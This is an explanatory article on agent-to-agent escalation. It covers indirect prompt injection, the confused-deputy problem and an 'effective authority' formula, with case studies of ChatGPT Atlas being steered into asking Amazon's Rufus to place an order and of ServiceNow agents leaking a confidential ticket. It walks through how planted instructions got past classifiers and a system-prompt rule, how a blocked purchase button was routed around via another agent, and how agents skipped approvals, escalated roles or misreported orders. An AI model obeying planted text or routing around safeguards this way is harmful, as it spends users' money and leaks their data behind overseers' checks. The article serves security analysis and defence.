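# Agent-to-agent escalation: when one AI system directs another to take a harmful action

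## How one AI system comes to act on another's word

Agent-to-agent escalation occurs when one AI system's output leads a second to take a harmful action that the first could not or would not take itself. These systems are agents, which are AI models that can act by calling tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a database, sends a message, runs a command or makes a payment. Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, passing on a task along with some authority to carry it out.

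Suppose a retailer runs two AI agents. The mail agent reads customers' messages and can ask other agents for help, but it has no access to money. The billing agent can issue refunds. A stranger emails the retailer text worded as an instruction to arrange a refund to a certain account. The mail agent processes the text while sorting the inbox and sends a request to the billing agent. The billing agent, which has had no contact with the stranger, receives a well-formed request from another of the retailer's own agents and issues the refund.

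Here the mail agent is the calling agent and the billing agent is the receiving agent. The stranger used indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or ticket, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. The chain crosses two trust boundaries, which are points where data or a request passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust and should be checked. The first is between the email and the mail agent, and the second is between the mail agent and the billing agent. Ordinary code enforces a hard boundary whatever the model decides, while a soft boundary depends on a model or classifier judging the situation correctly. The retailer had only soft boundaries. The roles of caller and receiver recur in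 the documented cases, including the order that the ChatGPT Atlas browser placed through Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.

### What MCP and A2A connect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) describe an MCP server as a program that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The application fetches the list, the model picks a tool, and the application sends the call and returns the result to the model. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of about 177,000 MCP tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65%, so a hijacked agent can now do more damage.

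Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its abilities and address in a standard format. Any other agent that finds the card can hand the first agent a task "without a human brokering the handoff", according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both standards. For example, Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to pass long-running tasks to agents inside apps.

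A2A and MCP often work together, since an agent that accepts a task over A2A may call MCP servers to complete it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that A2A differs in treating the agent at the other end as opaque, so the caller does not see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The receiving agent gets a message, but nothing in the basic exchange shows what the caller had been reading when it wrote the message.

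### Why a model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data

Older software can keep commands apart from content. In SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites, text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so that the database never executes the visitor's text. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text arrive in the same sequence. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

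Developers mark where text comes from with tags that assign each stretch a role, such as system, user or tool output. Models learn in training to give these roles different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal activations reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the tags' effects. The researchers then tagged real user messages as tool output. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the wording outweighed the tag, and the probe still gave the text a 76–88% probability of being a user's and at most 20% of being a tool's.

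The same measurement predicted behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the planted command least like user text, and 70% when it rated the command most like user text. This is good evidence for the mechanism in mid-sized models, though the probes have not yet been used on the largest ones. More reassuringly, in the same paper a standard injection failed at least 98% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorized familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

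Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because whether a text is an instruction depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that contains requests. Those requests are data if the user asks the agent to summarize the email, but the same words become instructions, within limits, if the user asks the agent to handle the requests.

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would carry out the mail agent's request, because a receiving agent exists to act on other agents' requests, and this request really is an instruction. The billing agent needs to establish whose authority is behind the request, which it cannot do from the text. The message's role label does not help much either. In Google Cloud's reference for its A2A interface, the role "user" covers all communication from the client to the server, and the sample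 client that Ghumare prints sends an agent's request under that role. The label shows which end of the connection sent the message, but not whether a person or a program wrote it. If the receiving agent's software then passes the message to its model as it would pass on a person's typing, the model cannot use the label to tell the two apart. A server can still check the client's credentials before accepting a task, but in the refund case that check would have passed, because the mail agent was the agent it appeared to be.

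The request also doesn't have to look suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible stories. For example, a harmful refund request can look like the ones a billing agent normally handles.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is decades older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, in a file in the system directory where it was stored. To let it write that file, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed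 it to write to any file in the directory, including the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler held the license, the operating system permitted the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and its own license. It had no way to state which it was using for a given file. This confusion gives the "confused deputy" its name. The term means a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using that authority for someone who lacks it.

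The refund chain has the same structure. The mail agent corresponds to the user who supplied the file name, and its request to the file name. The billing agent corresponds to the compiler, its standing permission to issue refunds to the compiler's license, and the lost money to the overwritten records. The payment system corresponds to the operating system. It confirms that the billing agent may issue refunds but has no way to check on whose behalf it issues them. The refund chain has one more link than the Tymshare case, because the mail agent is also a confused deputy. It used its right to send requests to the billing agent on behalf of a stranger who had no such right.

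Hardy explains why simple checks in the compiler would not have solved the problem. The compiler could not refuse all writes to the system directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. Refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody later added the license. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" to declare whose authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no such token to pass.

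David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose confusion developers can make rarer and less harmful but cannot remove. This is a problem for an agent version of switching hats, because a model that had to choose between its own authority and the caller's would choose by reading text, including text an attacker may have shaped. Capabilities would work better for agents. If the payment system required a token for each refund and the mail agent had none to pass on, the payment would fail however confused the billing agent was, as long as the billing agent had no standing permission to issue refunds.

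### Effective authority

Hardy's story also shows why a list of one program's permissions can mislead. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but could get it overwritten by asking the compiler. An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about, counting what other agents will do at its request. In set notation,

$$E(a) = P(a) \cup \bigcup_{b \in R(a)} E(b)$$

where $P(a)$ is the set of actions that agent $a$ may take itself, $R(a)$ is the set of agents that will act on its request, and $E(a)$ is its effective authority. The formula restates the idea and is not a published theorem. Where agents can call each other in a loop, read $E(a)$ as the combined permissions of $a$ and every agent that a chain of requests starting from $a$ can reach.

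Suppose the retailer replaces the billing agent with a records agent, which looks up customer files, and an outreach agent, which sends email to addresses outside the company. The mail agent may ask the records agent for help, and the records agent may ask the outreach agent.

| Agent | Own permissions, $P$ | Acts on its request, $R$ | Effective authority, $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | `send_external_email` | none | `send_external_email` |
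| Records | `read_customer_file` | Outreach | `read_customer_file`, `send_external_email` |
| Mail | `read_support_email` | Records | `read_support_email`, `read_customer_file`, `send_external_email` |

No single agent here can leak a customer's file to a stranger. The records agent cannot send anything outside, the outreach agent has no files to send, and the mail agent has no files and cannot send anything outside. Yet the mail agent's effective authority includes the whole leak, and the mail agent reads what strangers write. Acharya and Gupta describe a version with two tools, one that reads files and one that sends email, and call it "capability chaining". With agents, the capabilities are more widely separated, and different teams may have approved them. The mail agent's effective authority can also grow without anyone changing the mail agent. If the outreach agent is given permission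 to issue vouchers, the mail agent's effective authority then includes issuing vouchers, much as the compiler's old code became dangerous when the compiler acquired a license.

The formula overstates the danger when an agent's membership in $R(a)$ depends on the request. For example, the records agent might look up a delivery date for the mail agent but refuse to export a file. If that refusal depends only on a model's judgment, however, it is a soft boundary, and a cautious reviewer would still include the agent in $R(a)$.

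*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that delegation can widen authority unless explicit rules govern what passes along the chain, and proposes narrowing the available tools, budget and memory at each step. The strictest such rule would let a receiving agent use only permissions that its caller also holds. Each $E(b)$ in the formula then shrinks to $E(b) \cap P(a)$, and $E(a)$ falls back to $P(a)$. This would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent most of the useful work, because the mail agent asked for help with something it had no permission to do itself. A workable rule has to let the receiving agent use some permissions its caller lacks for a particular task, so there must be a way to establish who wanted the task done.

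### Where the harmful request comes from

In the refund example, planted text hijacks the calling agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies this route in systems where every agent is benign and the attacker controls only content, such as a web page or a file. In the simplest version, a user asks the system to open a file, and an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, gives the job to a file-reading agent. The file contains text that imitates a status report. The file-reading agent passes this false report back, and the orchestrator, still trying to complete the task, sends the file to an agent that runs code. The paper describes this as laundering because the attacker's request reaches the last agent as the output of a trusted one.

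The researchers tried the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time with some combinations of model and orchestrator. Earlier forms of indirect prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote a harmful script of its own, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

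*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in assuming that an agent is "honest but vulnerable". Without that assumption, the calling agent may be malicious, either because its operator built it to do harm or because its model is pursuing a harmful end. Scanning what the caller reads then achieves nothing, because there is no planted text to find. The A2A protocol lets agents from different companies work together without custom integration, and version 1.0 added signed agent cards, which cryptographically verify an agent's identity but not the honesty of its requests. The remaining protections are the receiving agent's refusals, which experiments on obedience to other agents try to measure, and the limits set by its permissions.

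Harmful behavior can also pass between agents without an attacker. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization among agents, notes that agents use results from other agents in their further planning, so a faulty result can cascade as easily as a hostile one. Suppose an agent skips an approval step to finish a task sooner and reports that the shortcut worked. A second agent reads the report and skips the step too. Anyone who traced the second agent's behavior to its source would find only the company's own agents, each correctly identified and doing its assigned work.

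## ChatGPT Atlas and Amazon's Rufus: a browser assistant asks a shop's assistant to buy

In August 2026, security researchers showed that an AI agent that could not press a shop's purchase button could still get an order placed by asking the shop's own assistant. The agent was ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, ChatGPT views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. The assistant was Amazon's Rufus, which Fortune (2025) described as able to browse the site, recommend products and put them in a cart. According to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, Rufus could also buy an item automatically once the price reached a set level, so it was designed to make purchases.

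The researchers work for Zenity, an Israeli AI security company, and their written account is Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*. They presented the work on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* notes that Zenity had announced a $125 million funding round earlier that week, so the company had a commercial interest in a striking result. The video and the picture of the order summary in Zenity's account are good evidence that the chain can work, but the account gives no success rate.

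### From a comment on X to an Amazon order

The chain ran as follows:

1. The researchers posted a comment under a post on X, the social network, leading to a website they controlled.
2. A user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from that thread.
3. Atlas read the comment along with the rest of the thread and went to the researchers' site, which posed as the newsletter's signup page and contained planted instructions.
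4. Following those instructions, Atlas opened Amazon in the user's account, put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own.
5. Atlas reached the final purchase button and stopped. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to continue, and it stopped every time.
6. They then had Atlas write to Rufus as if it were the customer and ask for the purchase to go through. Rufus placed the order.

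Rufus also misreported the order in its reply, saying an Xbox would arrive on Monday. A customer who later found that message in the chat would have been misled about what had been bought.

Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the user never has to click on anything harmful. The user does have to ask Atlas to act on that thread, and must already have given the agent access to an Amazon account set up for payment. Atlas did not have this access by default. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, report that they first had to switch agent mode into a "logged in" state, which then persisted. OpenAI advised people to use the logged-out mode whenever a task did not need their accounts. A newsletter signup rarely does, so a user who followed that advice would have avoided this attack. But someone who had switched to the logged-in mode for an earlier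 task would have had to remember to switch back.

### Intent collision

Zenity calls the method intent collision. The agent merges the user's request and an attacker's planted instructions into one plan, then pursues the attacker's goal as if it served the user's. Here the attacker wanted a tablet, and the planted page made the work on Amazon look like part of signing up for the newsletter the user wanted.

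Intent collision is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the attacker supplies a false connection between the user's request and a harmful action. In a cruder form, planted text simply replaces the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of replacement in which a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a malicious email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request has a fair chance of catching this, because the two are unrelated.

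Such a connection is hard to rule out because real tasks can require steps the user did not mention. Signing up for a newsletter can mean opening an email account to confirm an address, and booking a trip can mean checking a calendar. An agent that refused all such steps would be of little use. Agents therefore have to judge which extra steps the user would accept, and the page they are reading influences that judgment.

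Zenity inferred all this from Atlas's behavior, without measuring anything inside the model. Ye and colleagues' probes found that the models they studied represented text as a user's largely because of its wording, which may explain what Atlas did. But those models were smaller than the ones behind a commercial browser, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

### Four soft boundaries and one hard one

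Zenity described Atlas as the most hardened agentic browser it had tested, and Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury said the products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were more vulnerable, according to Antipov (2026), in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI said at launch that it had controls to stop the agent running code, downloading files or using autofill data.

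Most of the defenses between a malicious page and the user's accounts depended on a model's judgment. Zenity found three classifiers: one judged whether a page looked malicious, one looked for prompt injection, and one judged whether the user really intended to act on a sensitive site. The fourth defense was a line in Atlas's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, telling it to ask the user before sending a message. Zenity got past all four by changing how it presented its instructions, but not what they asked for.

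The difference between soft and hard is clearest in a companion attack on WhatsApp, which began with the same kind of comment on X. Atlas opened the user's WhatsApp account and sent a phishing message to every contact. The browser displayed its red marker for sensitive sites throughout, but the marker had no effect on what the agent did. The attack was a proof of concept, although an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), classed it as harm that had occurred.

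The same attackers found two sensitive actions protected differently in the same browser. They got past the written instruction that guarded the sending of messages, but in their attempts they did not get past the purchase button's protection, which according to Zenity was enforced in code. The comparison favors hard boundaries over written instructions.

Zenity judged the button's protection from outside, and a soft boundary that nobody has beaten yet can look exactly like a hard one. Atlas had also stopped without explanation when it first tried to open WhatsApp, and the cause turned out to be a classifier. OpenAI's own description is no more specific. The company wrote in December 2025 that agents "are designed to ask for your confirmation" before a purchase. Roesner and Kohlbrenner often could not tell from their tests whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had declined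 to do it. This uncertainty makes little difference to the Rufus step, because the order went through even if the button was completely secure.

The order went through because the boundary only stopped Atlas from pressing a button, while the user wanted nobody to spend their money without approval. Blocking the button would have been enough if it were the only way to order, but Atlas could also ask Rufus. In the notation used earlier, placing an order was outside $P(\text{Atlas})$, the actions Atlas could take itself, but inside $E(\text{Atlas})$ because Rufus belonged to $R(\text{Atlas})$, the agents that would act on Atlas's request. OpenAI enforced its rule with code in its own browser, and that code could not restrict Rufus, which ran on Amazon's systems.

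OpenAI would have found it difficult to close the second route with another hard boundary. Code can recognize a purchase button fairly easily because it is a fixed element on a page, but a question about a tablet's battery and a request to buy the tablet both pass through a chat box as typed text. Telling them apart means interpreting the words, which makes the boundary soft again. The hard alternative is to stop Atlas from typing to Rufus at all, but OpenAI would then have to do the same for every other shop's assistant and update the list as shops added new ones. Refusing Hardy's billing file by name would have had the same weakness.

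A better place for the limit is the system that creates the order. If Amazon required a person's approval for any order to a new address, the rule would apply whether the request came from a button, Rufus or some later feature. OpenAI recommends something similar in its guidance on resisting prompt injection. It compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who will sometimes be deceived, so the employer uses ordinary software to cap the refunds the worker can give. The comparison works well inside one company, which controls both the worker and the refund system. In the Atlas case, OpenAI controlled the hijacked agent but Amazon controlled the orders, so OpenAI could not set the most important limit.

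### What Rufus could see

Rufus was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It received an ordinary request from the customer's account to buy what was in the cart. As Zenity puts it, Rufus "was just asked". Training it to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because nobody had injected anything into it and the request contained no trick to detect.

Amazon's website also had little information to identify Atlas as an agent. The Columbia Journalism Review, examining how AI browsers get past paywalls, found that websites can't distinguish Atlas's agent from a person using a standard Chrome browser. Web crawlers usually identify themselves, so a site can treat them differently, but Atlas appeared in a site's records as a normal Chrome session. In an exchange over A2A, the receiving agent's software can at least check the client's credentials. Atlas and Rufus communicated through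 a chat box built for shoppers, with no such check.

Amazon's systems could in principle detect that the delivery address had changed shortly before the order, which might have raised suspicion. But shoppers also send gifts, so a new address alone proves nothing, and a shop that blocked every such order would annoy many honest customers. The shop could ask for an extra confirmation that the agent could not supply itself. Signed payment approvals are one attempt at this. Whether a shop may treat a customer's agent differently from the customer is also a legal question, which Amazon has raised in a lawsuit against Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser.

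### The same-origin policy and an agent that is logged in everywhere

The attack also got around the same-origin policy, which browsers have used since the 1990s to prevent code from one origin from reading or changing content from another. An origin is roughly a website's address, made up of the protocol, domain name and port. The policy stops a malicious site open in one tab from reading the bank balance shown in another.

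In a related attack, cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank. The browser automatically attaches the user's login cookie, so the bank treats the request as the user's own. Websites defend against this by placing a secret token in their forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. The malicious page cannot copy the token because the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the bank's page.

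An agent such as Atlas makes these defenses irrelevant without breaking them. Atlas read text on the researchers' site and then acted on Amazon in the user's own account, using Amazon's real pages and whatever tokens they contained. No code from the researchers' site reached Amazon, so the browser could enforce the policy perfectly throughout. PPC Land quotes Shivan Kaul Sahib, who heads privacy and security at the browser maker Brave, as writing that once an assistant obeys a malicious page, protections such as this policy are "all effectively useless". Roesner and Kohlbrenner write, more precisely, that the policy becomes only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

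They tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They put facts about a fictional Alice on pages on two domains, then asked each agent which animals she liked. If the page in view mentioned cats and a frame embedded from the other domain mentioned horses, an answer that included horses showed that the agent had read across origins. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all did this and could also type into pages. Brave's Leo, Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI mode did not read embedded frames and seemed unable to act on pages at all, which made them safer but much less useful.

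An agent can meet the preconditions for an attack without falling to one. The researchers stole data across origins only on Atlas, where the attack worked both from an outer page to an embedded one and in reverse. They had no working injection for the other three, though they were not trying to develop sophisticated ones. In one simple test, they told each agent to take any actions specified by the page. Atlas complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. This seems at odds with Zenity's ranking of Atlas as the most hardened, but the tests measured different things. In this test the user had told the agent to obey the page, whereas Zenity's team tried to deceive agents whose users had given no such instruction.

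The two accounts also differ on whether Atlas could use several tabs at once. Zenity describes it as reasoning over all of them together, but in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests agent mode could not read a second tab. The Amazon purchase did not require using several tabs at once, because Atlas only had to go from one site to the next and retain what it had read.

### Would extending the policy to agents have stopped the purchase?

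An obvious remedy is to apply a same-origin rule to the agent itself. The security firm Trail of Bits proposes one in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, after attacking several unnamed browsers. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the agent's conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests to any origin. If it contained one origin, the agent could make requests only to that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model's output.

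Applied to Zenity's chain, the rule gives the results below. Each row assumes that the steps before it had somehow gone through.

| Atlas's next step | Origins already in the conversation | Result under the extended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the researchers' site | X | Blocked, since only requests to X are allowed |
| Open Amazon | X, researchers' site | Blocked, since no requests are allowed |
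| Fill the cart and change the address | X, researchers' site, Amazon | Blocked |
| Ask Rufus to place the order | X, researchers' site, Amazon | Blocked |

The purchase would have failed at the first step, before Rufus was involved. The rule is also a hard boundary based on the number of origins, not on whether a page looks suspicious, so better-written planted text would not get around it.

The rule would also have stopped the user. A genuine newsletter linked from X usually has its signup form on another site, and the rule treats that site the same as the researchers'. It would also prevent the agent from comparing prices at two shops. As written, the rule removes most of the reason for having an agent in a browser, although Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible "when well-designed". Letting users approve each new site would restore some of that usefulness, but it would also bring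 back a weakness that Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out, which is that people do not reliably notice warnings and are worn down by frequent requests for permission.

The policy would also fail to stop an attack that takes place entirely on Amazon. In the table, it blocks the request to Rufus only because of where Atlas had been earlier. The request itself does not break the rule, since the cart and the assistant both belong to Amazon's site. If the planted text had been in an Amazon product review, and the user had asked Atlas to summarize the reviews, the list of origins would contain only Amazon, and the policy would allow requests to Amazon. Atlas could then fill the cart, change the address and write to Rufus.

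Nobody has published that version of the attack, so we don't know whether Atlas would have complied. Trail of Bits did demonstrate a same-site attack on Instagram, using a malicious direct message. When the user asked the agent for a summary, it collected contact names or pieces of other messages, which could then be sent out through Instagram's own chat. The firm warns that any site showing content from other users is vulnerable to this, and Amazon shows such content in its reviews.

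Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest several directions for research without settling on one design, including running a separate, isolated agent for each origin. The agent reading X would then have no access to Amazon, which would have stopped Zenity's chain but not the version with the planted review. If a task needed both sites, the isolated agents would have to pass requests to each other, and each would have to decide whether to trust what the other sent.

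They also discuss Google's design for Chrome, which limits an agent to origins related to the task. Amazon has no obvious connection with a newsletter, so a list of allowed origins fixed before the agent read any web page would have kept Atlas off Amazon. They note that it is unclear how Google determines which origins are related and how well that decision withstands malicious input. If a model can add sites as the task develops, an attacker would use intent collision to get Amazon added.

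Another of their suggestions, which comes closer to addressing the Rufus problem, is to reserve certain sensitive actions for real users through a part of the interface that an agent cannot operate. Its value depends on who enforces it. If the browser protects only its own click on the purchase button, the user gets roughly the protection Atlas already had. The shop could have stopped Rufus too by requiring the user to approve the order, however it was requested.

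### OpenAI's response and what has changed since

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February OpenAI acknowledged the report, citing "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments", and called resistance to such attacks an active area of work. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* confirms that there was still no patch when Zenity published in August. Zenity considers a patch impossible, because an agentic browser is meant to read content and act on it. Antipov adds that OpenAI said it had later strengthened Atlas's defenses and extended the same measures to the browser features in the ChatGPT app. This is compatible with the lack of a patch, since general hardening can make an attack fail more often without making it impossible. Nobody has published a repeat of the attack against the stronger defenses.

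In December 2025, three weeks before Zenity's report, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the risk can fall over time. To reduce it, the company trained a language model to attack Atlas's browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacking model proposes a text to plant, a simulator shows how the agent would reason and respond, and the attacker revises the text and tries again. It learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it found and gave the improved version to all users. Zenity does not identify the version it tested, so its attack may have succeeded against either the improved agent or the earlier one.

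The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. If OpenAI is right that some injections will always succeed, the damage depends on what a hijacked agent can reach. For Atlas, that included anything Rufus would do when asked.

Neither product still exists in the form that Zenity attacked. Amazon discontinued the standalone Rufus on 13 May 2026 and moved its abilities into a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, according to ChatAI's *Amazon Is Turning Alexa Into an AI Shopping Agent* (2026). Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August, four days after the Black Hat talk. The closure was not a reaction to the talk, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) had reported it on 10 July as part of a reorganization of OpenAI's products. Zenity's disclosure timeline mentions only OpenAI, and the reports by SecurityWeek, CTech and Antipov include no comment from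 Amazon.

In Atlas's replacement, the ChatGPT desktop app, ChatGPT can work across tabs and download files, which OpenAI had ruled out for Atlas's agent at launch, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The built-in browser keeps its logins separate from those in Chrome. This gives limited protection, because ChatGPT can also work in the user's Chrome, on sites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

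There are also new checks. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a related feature that asks by default before it uses any website and requires separate confirmation for consequential actions. In Zenity's scenario, a user signing up for a newsletter would have been asked to allow the use of Amazon, and might have found that strange enough to refuse. For the desktop app, OpenAI states that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before making purchases. How much that helps depends on what counts as making a purchase. If the check applies only when ChatGPT completes the checkout itself, a hijacked agent could still ask Alexa for Shopping to complete it. If the check also covers messages to a shop's assistant, a model will have to judge whether each message is a request to buy something.

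## ServiceNow: enterprise agents that find and recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support and HR. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents that read, sort and update the records behind those services. If one agent cannot finish a job alone, a feature called agent discovery can find another to help, even when nobody has placed the two in the same workflow. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed how an attacker could use agent discovery to leak a confidential ticket when an administrator asked for a ticket summary.

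On ServiceNow's platform, the attacker did not need to know which other agents existed, because the software that finds agents to help with legitimate tasks also found one to help with the attacker's task. In the Atlas attack, by contrast, the researchers had to choose Rufus themselves and direct the browser to it.

### How Now Assist agents find each other

Discovery depends on three settings, and all of them were on by default when AppOmni ran its test:

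- **Model.** The language model behind the agents must support discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own Now LLM, which was the default, or Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- **Team.** The agents must belong to the same team. When a company deploys several agents to one chat channel, such as the standard Virtual Agent chatbot, the platform puts them in one team automatically.
- **Discoverable flag.** Each agent must carry a flag that makes it visible to the search. The platform sets this flag when someone publishes the agent.

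Two background components then coordinate the agents. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When a task needs an agent, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one, but only among discoverable agents in the team for the channel where the conversation began. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators do not realize that these components exist.

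In the retailer example, somebody had decided that the mail agent could ask the records agent for help, but ServiceNow's defaults don't require anyone to make that decision. $R(a)$, the set of agents that will act on agent $a$'s request, can include every other discoverable agent on the same channel. A channel with ten agents has 90 possible pairings of caller and receiver, and an eleventh agent adds 20 more. Whoever publishes the eleventh agent may be thinking only about what it will do for users, but its tools also become available to the other ten agents.

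### The ticket test

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. The two relevant ones came ready-made from ServiceNow. One categorizes IT incidents and can read and summarize tickets. The other, Record Management, can read, create and update tickets and similar records.

Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's. ServiceNow's access control lists (ACLs), which are rules about who may read or change a record, kept this user out of a confidential ticket, INC0000001. The user then filed a new ticket, INC0000002, with planted instructions in its description. The instructions described copying the confidential text into INC0000002 as a required step before the agent's real task, and suggested finding other agents if it could not do this alone. When the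 administrator asked the summarizing agent to read INC0000002, the following steps occurred.

| Step | Who or what acted | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|---|
| File INC0000002 with planted instructions | Low-privileged user | Low-privileged user's |
| Read INC0000002 | Summarizing agent | Administrator's |
| Find an agent that can edit records | ReAct Engine and Orchestrator | Choice limited by team and discoverable flag |
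| Copy the confidential text into INC0000002 | Record Management agent | Administrator's |
| Open INC0000002 and read the copied text | Low-privileged user | Low-privileged user's |

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores text in a record and waits for an agent to read it on behalf of someone with more authority.

No ACL failed. The administrator was entitled to read the confidential ticket and edit INC0000002, and the low-privileged user was entitled to read INC0000002 because that user had filed it. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, so they copied the text with the administrator's authority even though the low-privileged user was the one who wanted it copied. The platform had a record of who owned INC0000002, but the permission checks on the copying did not use it. Provenance tracking, as in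 Multi-CaMeL, aims to keep that kind of information attached to text as it moves between agents.

The test also shows that an agent's reach on this platform depends on both its tools and its user's permissions. The summarizing agent had the administrator's permissions but no tool for copying the data, so it used discovery to find the Record Management agent, which had one. If the low-privileged user had started the conversation, the Record Management agent would have had the same tool, but the ACLs would have kept it out of the confidential ticket. The attacker therefore needed a reader with wide permissions, such as an administrator who handles other people's tickets.

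AppOmni describes worse outcomes from more complex planted text. In one scenario, an agent gave the malicious user the administrator role, which would outlast the conversation and let that user act directly. On a system set up to send email, AppOmni could also get an agent to email the contents of records to an outside address. The company explains these cases in less detail than the ticket copy and gives no success rate for any of them. The AI Agent Index, a public catalog of AI agents and their safety practices, lists the work as risk research rather than an incident.

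ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. According to ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, the company's current filter, Now Assist Guardian, uses a small language model to look for injection attempts. This makes the filter a soft boundary. Such filters do stop some attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a multi-agent application on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications, and found that turning on Bedrock's built-in filter stopped its attacks. The two teams used different attacks on different systems, so their results don't show that Amazon's filter is better.

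### A bug or a setting?

When AppOmni reported the behavior, ServiceNow replied that it was intended. The company then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. Costello agreed that the software was working as designed ("it isn't a bug in the AI") and found the discovery alarming for that reason. The two companies disagree about whether customers should have to turn this behavior off themselves.

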